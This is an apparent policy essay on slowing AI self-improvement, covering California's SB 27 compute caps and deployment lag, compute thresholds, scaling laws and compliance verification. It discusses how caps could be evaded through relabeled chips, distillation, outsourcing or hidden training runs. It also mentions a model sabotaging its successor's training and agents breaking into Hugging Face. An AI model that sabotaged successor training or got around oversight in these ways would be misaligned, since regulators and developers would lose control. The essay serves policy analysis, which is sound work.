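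Suppose a company has 1 million identical chips. It uses 600,000 for training and experiments to make its models more capable, 350,000 to serve customers and 50,000 for safety research. Under the minimum shares, it would have to use 700,000 to serve customers and 250,000 for safety research. That would leave 50,000 for making models more capable, a twelfth as many as before. A set of experiments that used to take a month would take a year.

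The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the company would drop its least promising experiments first. It could also buy more chips. With 2 million, it could use 100,000 for this research, and the same experiments would take six months. Because a limit on shares allows more research as a company adds chips, the group would measure the models' capabilities regularly and adjust the percentages. Large companies would also be allowed more research than small ones, and a laboratory with few customers would have to find more, rent out its chips or leave them idle.

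Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The group suggests about nine months. If a model finished training on January 1, the company could sell it immediately but could not use it to help build a successor until October. The wait would delay both the new model's contribution to faster research and any attempt by the model to sabotage its successor's training.

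The last option is a limit on risk itself, which independent assessors would estimate. For example, a company might have to keep its chance of causing human extinction or a similar disaster below 1 percent a month. This could reward developers for choosing safer methods, but even its supporters acknowledge that the estimates would be subjective. That limit is also lax, because a company that stayed at 1 percent every month would have an 11 percent chance of causing such a disaster within a year.

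### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which uses two of these ideas. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Becker said at the launch that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said companies skip basic precautions because of competition: "Nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind."

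According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), the bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) puts the number of companies covered at five.

From April 2027, each of these developers could use no more than a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. A second rule, the deployment lag, would bar a developer from using a frontier model to automate frontier research for a set period after any change to the model's parameters. During that period, the developer could still train the model, test it, offer it to customers or use it for safety and security. The bill leaves both the percentage and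 the length of the lag blank.

Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divided their compute. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could set other limits on the speed of development or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. According to Focal News, the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the state's attorney general and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors.

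California's November report recommended giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successors). SB 27 would grant roughly that power, and Mowshowitz thinks the bill goes further than the report in some places. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package of bills also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. This appears to be SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium.

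Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors. They hope it might slow development, but say that, "quite optimistically," the delay would be a year or so at most. They fear that April 2027 will be too late. One of them thinks there is an even chance that AI will be doing research at a superhuman level by May.

Congress is considering three bills that would instead let the government block dangerous models after testing them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, so California's limits could apply alongside them.

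### Ways around the limits

Both of SB 27's main rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company might avoid them by doing its research with smaller models, and Lifland and colleagues consider this one of the bill's two biggest weaknesses. They think a new model just under that threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that the lag would allow.

Whether a new model could catch up with an older one that used more compute depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose the lag is nine months and the older model used ten times as much compute. For the new model to catch up through better methods alone, the compute needed for a given capability would have to fall about 22-fold a year, which is within the range that Barnett cites. If the older model used a hundred times as much, the fall would have to be more than 400-fold a year, far outside that range. So the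 exemption looks less damaging where the older model is one of the very largest, unless distillation from a stronger model makes up the difference. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Without any exemption, however, a company would have to apply the lag to every small model it uses in research, including simple ones that pose no danger.

Outsourcing might be even easier. A startup not covered by the law could immediately use a large developer's newest model for AI research, and the computing would not count toward the developer's cap. If the startup then sold its results back, the developer would have lost little time. The law could forbid such purchases, but ideas also spread through publications and job changes.

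SB 27 also measures computing power in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company has equal numbers of old and new chips, does its research on the old ones and serves customers with the new ones. An old chip performs 1 unit of work a second. A new one performs 2 units when it uses 16-bit numbers and 4 when it uses less precise 8-bit numbers. Research takes one-third of the company's computing power if the company counts with 16-bit numbers, but one-fifth if it counts each chip at its top speed. If research were capped at 25 percent, the company could comply just by switching to the second method.

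Miotti's draft treaty has a similar problem. It defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so a literal reading might exclude much of today's training, which uses shorter numbers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues closes this gap by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A state could solve California's problem in much the same way, by prescribing one formula for every company, but it would have to update the formula when new kinds of chips appeared.

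Some people who want a slower pace doubt that shares of compute are the right thing to limit. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes other parts of SB 27 but told followers that fractional compute caps were a concern. Developers would find it harder to avoid a limit on the capability of finished models by relabeling chips, but such a limit would depend on capability tests or perplexity, which have their own problems.

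### What counts as self-improvement

Engineers have used software to help write software for decades, and AI companies now use their models throughout their work. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear definition, Lorica writes, "I'm not sure what a ban would actually prohibit."

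This is a serious objection to a law that simply forbids self-improvement. Scher and colleagues avoid part of it because their treaty would presume that any unauthorized AI development above its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, so inspectors could count operations instead of judging intentions. SB 27 also replaces the general idea of self-improvement with narrower rules about compute and which models a company may use.

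The narrower rules still need definitions. Designing a new training algorithm clearly counts as frontier research and correcting a mistake in a customer's payroll software clearly doesn't, but a company might also use a model to speed up its data storage, which helps both customers and researchers. Lifland and colleagues call the bill's definition of the lag good but "somewhat vague". Because the lag starts again whenever the parameters change, a small safety correction could also keep a company from using the model internally for months. The law could exempt such corrections, but someone would then have to decide which changes qualified.

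Lorica also questions proposals that a model should spend three to nine months in public use before it helps with research, because ordinary use may never reveal what the model would do with access to a company's training systems. That is a good reason not to rely on public use as a safety test, but the delay would still serve its other purpose of stopping each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. Lorica accepts that "short delays to complete safety testing seem like a reasonable compromise".

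### Rivals abroad

A state or country that slows its own companies can't slow companies elsewhere. When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, the state's chamber of commerce argued that the bill would keep businesses from developing technology that could protect Californians from "dangerous models developed in territories beyond California's control" (CalChamber 2024). The objection applies more strongly to SB 27, which is intended to slow companies down, than to SB 1047, which mostly required precautions.

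Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would also slow China. Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation, and spies can only steal methods that have already been discovered. This is probably partly true, but Chinese companies also do original research, so they would slow down less than American ones and the American lead would shrink.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A year's delay from SB 27 would be longer than that lead. The bill would slow American companies without stopping them, so the lead might last longer than six months, but it would delay AI development worldwide by less than a year. Its supporters mostly hope to use the time to negotiate a wider agreement. Barnett, who favors restraint, agrees that a country slowing down alone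 risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting limits of almost any kind need international verification.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that if it were possible to slow development effectively, "we think that would likely be a good thing". The article agrees with Anthropic's warning but argues that the company has understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

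### Delayed benefits and government power

Any effective slowdown would postpone good uses of AI along with bad ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up beneficial abilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead. Existing models would remain available, and the exceptions would protect some medical and other specialized work. But a general model that helped biologists with many diseases would not fit easily into narrow exceptions, so patients could wait longer for treatments it would have helped find.

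Better AI can also help defenders, as the chamber of commerce argued. Scher and colleagues answer that defense won't always keep up. Engineers might eventually secure every important computer system, but attackers could have a model that finds the flaws before anyone has repaired them, and some biological weapons might be too hard to defend against however much is spent. This is a good argument for slowing the development of the most dangerous abilities, but a weaker one against all large general models, since some of them would help with the repairs.

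The same measures would give governments great power over research. Officials would know who owned the chips, approve training code and question scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That danger arises only if someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which they consider unlikely with current methods. Their stronger reply is that a treaty can restrict officials as well as companies, by defining officials' powers narrowly and making their decisions public.

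SB 27 would affect far fewer people, since it covers only the largest developers. Mowshowitz expects some critics to call it regulatory capture anyway, and answers that it would put the leading companies at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz is less confident about government power. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would have opposed such a law because officials might apply it badly or too aggressively, but changed position after coming to believe that self-improving AI could be less than a year away. Someone who thinks it is ten years away could accept the rest of the reasoning and still not want an emergency-services office to decide every three months how much AI research a company may do.

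## Does training compute still track what models can do?

Compute thresholds and caps are useful only if models trained with more computation can generally do more. In 2020 this relationship looked like one of the firmest findings in AI. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of the researchers behind the finding, said regulators should not look only at the size of a single training run.

### Scaling laws

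In 2020 McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and their colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and measured each one's loss, the average error in its predictions. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute, and some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Developers could use the curve from a few small models to predict the loss of a far larger one before paying to train it.

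Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and published a more exact version in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the lowest possible error, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. A / N^α is the error added by having too few parameters, and B / D^β is the error added by having too little data. The DeepMind group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

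Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against data. With the best split, the formula reduces to

L = 1.69 + k / C^0.154

where C is training compute and k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30 percent of the error above the floor. Extended to today's scale, far beyond the models in the experiments, the formula gives a loss of about 1.85 at 10^25 FLOP and 1.80 at 10^26. The whole difference between the European and American thresholds comes to 0.05. Nobody can work out from the formula whether that 0.05 includes the ability to break into a company's servers.

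A scaling law also describes only one training recipe at a time, because better data or a better architecture changes the constants. For example, the DeepMind paper compares Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with an earlier DeepMind model that had 280 billion and used the same compute. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and did better on most tests.

The scaling law is still useful within a single company. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But a government has to compare models from different companies and different years, after all the training that follows pre-training.

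### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized compute thresholds in July 2024 in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker considered thresholds shortsighted because they ignore techniques that improve a model's results while it runs, and because they wrongly assume a stable relationship between compute and capability. She also denied that more compute always meant more risk.

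Later that year, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that officials have to raise a threshold as chips get cheaper, but that a higher threshold misses small, efficient models. Ball put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and noted that, 18 months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original version on key benchmarks.

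Hooker's specific predictions have held up. Two months after her paper, OpenAI released o1, which does better when it has longer to reason. GPT-5, released a year later, is a clear case of less compute producing a better model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis which found that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. According to the analysis's title, GPT-6 probably wouldn't repeat this.

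Her general verdict on thresholds is harder to accept in full. Compute can be a poor measure of danger and still be a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, and Heim and Koessler propose using it only for that. Ansari, who is just as critical of relying on training compute alone, would keep thresholds as a "pre-screen".

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people outside the company overestimate how much compute it uses to train its models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish confirmed that the totals include post-training.

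SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model, so most of the year's Claude models fall outside its definition. The law probably still applies to Anthropic, because it covers any developer that has trained a model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and now thinks several of them took less than 10^26. If so, even a careful outside estimate was at least three times too high for those models.

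The disclosure also casts some doubt on the figure of 10^27 for leading models. EconoTimes gives no source for it. The figure could be right for some companies' largest models, though most developers keep their totals secret. But assuming that any model near the frontier used about 10^27 would have been wrong by a factor of ten or more for most of the year's Claude models.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. He wants regulators to consider models' abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well as compute, and he repeats Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25. He thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

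IT之家 also reports that he said reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If so, this would be the most serious failure of a compute threshold so far. But the agents in that incident ran on OpenAI's models, and he says Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures.

Compute still matters, however. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest paid for things like serving customers, experiments and other models. Some of those experiments presumably produced the methods that made the training runs so efficient, but counting only the compute used in each model's final run leaves the experiments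 out.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's figures for 13 models show that progress in pre-training has been unsteady. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, the decline would be expected to slow, because each further reduction takes more compute as the loss approaches its floor. So OpenAI either increased its compute enormously, found much better methods, or did both.

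Pre-training is also hard to use as a measure of capability for the years when it progressed slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, almost entirely through post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Some writers doubt that the recent fall shows faster research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, using plenty of spare computing capacity. This explanation fits the public record and would mean that more compute was part of the cause. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that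 OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

Two capability indices stayed on trend while the loss did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note that tries to explain this difference. Its hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use a long output, so a model might get much better at predicting single tokens without gaining as much from writing thousands of them. Compute is therefore an uncertain guide to loss, which is itself an uncertain guide to ability.

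### How fast the compute requirement falls

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an older estimate from Epoch AI that the compute needed for a fixed capability halves about every 8 months. A tenfold drop takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months at that rate. President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. If that rate held, a model that only just crossed the threshold then would have had an equal trained with 10^25 FLOP by January 2026.

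More recent estimates suggest that the training compute needed to reach a given capability is falling faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that it falls tenfold each year, counting post-training. At that rate, it halves every 3.6 months and drops from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in one year instead of more than two. Ho gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold a year.

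*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how much less compute developers need each year to match an ability that another model has already reached. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on an average weighted by the analyst's own judgment. MIRI campaigns for limits on AI development, but its forecast for the following year was lower than the figure in the paper's title, at about 20-fold with a range from 2 to 200.

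| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models from 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold | 8 months | 27 months |
| Ho, low end of range | 2-fold | 12 months | 40 months |
| Ho, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Ho, high end of range | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 7 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.9 months | 10 months |
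| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

These numbers are unreliable. Ho found published estimates for pre-training that ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The estimates depend on each model's compute, ability and release date, but companies rarely publish the compute. Some trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models, which can produce absurd results such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. One critic argued that one of Ho's own papers might have overstated the rate by a factor of up to nine because it assumed that every company had equally good methods. Developers also train models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

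McCandlish's disclosure suggests an error in the other direction, because analysts who assumed too much compute for recent closed models would have underestimated how efficient those models were. There is also some agreement between methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models on a common scale of ability without using dates or compute, then calculated a rate of progress consistent with earlier work.

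The uncertainty has limited importance for legislators. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a threshold aimed at a particular ability is ten times too high after 40 months, and legislatures often leave statutes unchanged for longer than that.

### Better data, and methods that need scale

A tenfold efficiency gain every year seems implausible. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so its methods would have to be about a million times as efficient, even though both models are transformers with much in common. Ho thinks better data explains a large part of the gain. Developers once trained on raw web pages and now use heavily filtered text and artificial examples designed to teach the skills they want.

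Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, which is slower than doubling every year.

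That is far below Ho's guess, but the experiment stopped at 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold, and covered only pre-training. Some methods help much more at large scale. In a study that Ho describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend lines to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but this extrapolates across at least five powers of ten. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP and three-quarters of it at 10^25.

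Methods of this kind slightly strengthen the case for thresholds, because a small developer who copies the leaders' architecture wouldn't get the full benefit without a similar budget. Better data is less reassuring, because a company can buy it or generate it with someone else's model, and much of that work isn't counted in training FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

Both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but one FLOP of it can add more ability than one FLOP of pre-training, especially for work that a computer can check, such as programming. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Another analysis on Epoch AI's list found that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer,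 at least on some benchmarks.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The speedup may be a single large step at each company. On this reading, the most likely reason Anthropic's came later is that it scaled up reasoning training later. A regulator could adjust a threshold once for such a step, but would probably notice it only after it had happened.

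A distilled model learns from a teacher model, and the compute used to train the teacher counts toward the teacher's total, not the distilled model's. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. A threshold can therefore catch the first model with a dangerous ability and miss the copies distilled from it. Distillation may also partly explain Anthropic's low totals. Nesov suspects, without firm evidence, that the company distilled Opus 4.8 from an early version of Mythos.

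Inference compute loosens the link without any further training. Suppose a model finds a working attack on 5 percent of its attempts, a program can check each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

A model that usually fails on a single attempt can have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts, with no change in training compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers once might need only 10^24 if the model can sample many answers or reason for longer. These FLOP figures are illustrative, not measured.

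Empirical evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when companies began using more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. *The Price of Progress* (2025), quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also estimates that the computation needed to run models on a given task falls about threefold a year. It bases this estimate on the falling prices of open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

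Extra inference helps most where a right answer is easy to recognize, and the user pays for it again with every task. A company serving millions of people might find 60 attempts per question too expensive, but a criminal who needs only one working attack would be able to afford them.

### What compute can still predict

People who say that training compute tracks capability may mean that it does so across all models, that it does so among models from the same period, or that a fixed compute threshold in a law will stay useful. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

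Across all models ever trained, compute predicts capability. A typical model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do far more than one trained with 10^21. But newer models are usually trained with better methods as well as more compute, so part of this correlation comes from the better methods.

Among models released at about the same time, a large gap in training compute still indicates a difference in capability, but a small gap doesn't. Scaling laws support this for models that one company trains with one method, but differences in method make comparisons between companies less reliable. If a company's methods are three times as efficient as a rival's, a model it trains with 8 × 10^25 FLOP should match one the rival trains with 2.4 × 10^26. The first model would be below the American threshold and the second well above it. A hundredfold gap would be much harder to close without distillation or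 heavy use of inference. Nobody can measure the relationship between compute and capability properly while most developers keep their compute totals secret.

The evidence is clearly against leaving a compute threshold fixed. In 2023, the threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to cover the next generation of models. Three years later, some models have advanced the frontier without reaching it.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this, and their simplest answer is to lower the threshold. Moving it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic and AB 1 propose, would bring many of the missed models back under the law. By Ho's best guess, though, that makes up for only one year of progress, so another tenfold cut would be needed in late 2027. The threshold would then be 10^24 FLOP, and a training run of that size costs only about $1.4 million at current prices.

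Updating the compute threshold regularly would work better than lowering it once, provided officials do so. The EU's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act came into force. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, one that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start of that period needed only about 10^23 by the end. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised lawmakers to be ready to replace training compute as the measure, as well as to change the threshold.

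The other answer is to add a second test, such as one based on research spending, which would cover Anthropic however little compute any one of its models used. But it could miss a small company that developed a dangerous ability some time after the leaders did. That delay is already short in hacking, where Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was only six or seven months behind the best closed ones.

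## How compliance could be checked

Even an up-to-date compute threshold works only if the government can find out how much compute a company has used. Governments now mostly have to rely on what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary testing program, and found that none included an independent way to confirm that a compute figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed all its training runs.

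California's SB 53 also starts from what companies disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify": companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence, and government bodies check it. They think California still needs to strengthen the checking. This is hard for outsiders to do, as they showed when they overestimated Anthropic's training compute.

Self-reported figures can be useful. Income tax relies on them too, but tax offices can check them against figures from employers and banks, and can demand receipts. So far, AI regulators have few such ways to check, and how much they need them depends on the rule they are enforcing.

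### What a regulator would have to see

The rules in this table run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Rule | What the regulator has to observe | What the company or country has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or cap on total compute | The number and type of chips, how long they ran and how hard they worked | Figures it already keeps for billing and planning |
| Cap on the share of compute used for research | The same figures for the whole company, plus the purpose of each job | Its research priorities |
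| Capability threshold | How the model performs in tests | The model itself, sometimes with its safeguards off |
| Limit on architecture | The design, or the code that runs the model | One of its most valuable secrets |
| Rule on training methods | The data, code and rewards used throughout training | Nearly everything about how it trains |
| Ban on secret training | Every large group of chips, including any that nobody declared | Possibly its military sites |

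A cap on the share of computing used for a particular purpose is much harder to check than a cap on total computing. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether an AI agent is repairing a customer's website or planning an experiment for the company's next model. A meter can add up the operations, but someone has to look at the jobs to sort them by purpose.

Chip counts don't help a regulator check compliance with a capability rule. The regulator needs time to examine the model and good tests, which have their own weaknesses. But it doesn't need to know how the company built the model, so a capability rule can be less intrusive than a rule on architecture.

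To check a limit on opaque serial depth (the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down), someone has to see the design and confirm that the model in use follows it. Interviews with employees might reduce how much the company has to show. Training methods take more work to check, because a developer normally settles the architecture before a big run but may change the data and rewards many times over several months.

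The last row is hard to check for a logical reason as well as a practical one. A company can prove that it carried out a training run by producing the records, but a run that never happened leaves no records. An inspector has to check indirectly, by accounting for all the chips and all their working time to see whether any was left for a secret run.

### Estimating compute from the chips

The basic estimate takes one line:

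compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that the work achieves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends this formula for cloud companies that have to report how much compute each customer used.

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilization of 40 percent does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A data center with 30,000 of these chips does 1.2 × 10^19 a second and would reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. Sixteen of these chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is 1 percent of that threshold.

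Utilization is usually the least certain number. An auditor might know that 30,000 chips ran for 96 days but not how efficiently. At 30 percent utilization they would have done 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and at 50 percent 1.2 × 10^26, so the auditor might not be able to tell whether the company had crossed the threshold. Where nobody has measured utilization, Avellar and Grunewald would assume a standard value or infer it from the electricity the chips drew.

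The formula is more reliable for calculating a maximum. At full speed, those chips could have done at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations. A regulator can ignore any group of chips whose maximum is below the threshold, as long as it calculates the maximum using the peak speed for the number format that gives the highest total.

An auditor can make a second estimate from the model itself, using the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The two estimates should roughly agree. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company reported 2.788 million chip-hours. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, which is a believable third of the top speed of a 10^15 FLOP/s chip. If a company reported enough chip-hours for three times its declared compute, an auditor would want to know why, though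 there might be an innocent reason, such as failed runs or experiments.

### Company records and outside audits

A company's own records are the easiest evidence to collect because engineers already keep them. Schedulers log which job ran on which chips, and the finance department has invoices for chips and electricity. An auditor who compares these sources can find mistakes, forgotten runs and careless definitions. The regulator has to trust the auditor to be competent and independent, and trust the company to hand over everything.

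Audits of this kind could begin now, but audits that would reliably catch deliberate deception could not. Ansari describes a scale with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The top level involves short-notice visits, laboratory tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring. The experts who proposed the scale consider its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

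SB 27's cap on research compute would begin on April 1, 2027, but Lifland and colleagues point out that the bill wouldn't require independent verification of companies' compute reports until October 1, 2028. During those 18 months the regulator would have no power to audit the companies itself, so the state would have little way of telling whether the companies' monthly reports were true.

The attorney general could still go to court. For each violation and each day, the bill allows fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The text leaves the percentage blank. Such fines would make a company's lawyers careful, but a prosecutor needs evidence, and during the gap it would probably have to come from an employee willing to talk.

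Lifland and colleagues list weak verification among their secondary concerns, but it arguably deserves a higher place. One of them gives even odds that AI will be doing superhuman research by May 2027, which is 17 months before anyone independent would have to check the cap.

Few people have ever audited an AI company's computing, which may justify postponing full audits, but it doesn't justify denying the regulator the power to demand records on the first day. The legislature has time to change this, though not much if it wants to keep the April date. White reports that the new session begins in earnest on January 4.

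### Evaluators who work inside the company

AB 1, the other major California bill, would put evaluators inside the largest developers. An evaluator who works in the building can ask an engineer what a job is for on the day it runs, notice that a project has changed its name, and learn which warnings managers took seriously, while an auditor who comes once a year sees finished documents. Embedded evaluators are therefore especially useful for checking shares of compute and training methods, where the records mean little without an explanation. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have connected the warnings that its managers missed before the break-in at Hugging Face, though better management might also have done so.

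The cost is mostly salaries, which is small for a company that spends billions on chips. Secrecy is a bigger problem. An evaluator would learn what a developer's rivals most want to know, and might later want a job with one of them, so the company has to trust the evaluator not to talk. The public also has to trust that the evaluator won't become too friendly with the company. The state would assign the evaluators, so companies at least couldn't pick lenient ones.

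The job moves of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* show how small this field is. Of its 13 writers, one has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California emergency-services office that would set limits under SB 27, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but a state that wants several evaluators in each large developer would be hiring from the same small group as the developers, who can pay more.

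### Reports from cloud companies

Many developers rent chips, so regulators could check what those developers report against the rental companies' records, much as tax offices check tax returns against records from employers and banks. Cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours used, the network connections and the power drawn for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates these records as usable today.

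In the reporting system Avellar and Grunewald describe, the cloud company would collect a customer's logs, apply the compute formula to each job, add up the results and compare the total with the hours it had billed. It would send its findings to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year. A lighter version, which Ansari attributes to Egan and Heim, would only count chip-hours and issue a warning when a customer reached a set fraction of the threshold. With the chips in the earlier example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a warning at the halfway point would come at about 35 million.

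Chip-hours alone don't show whether a customer was training a model or running one. Software can sometimes distinguish the two from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. Even with that accuracy, most warnings could be false if training runs are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six warnings would be false. The tests also involved only customers who weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software works on customers who are.

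A cloud report also covers only the chips that a company rents out. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers, so a report on those models from its cloud division would be another self-reported figure. Some customers use several cloud companies at once, so one company's report would miss some of their computing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud, but this would need new rules and probably new legislation. As of July 2026, American export law didn't directly regulate cloud access. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the government regulate it where national security was at stake.

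### Counting chips and visiting them

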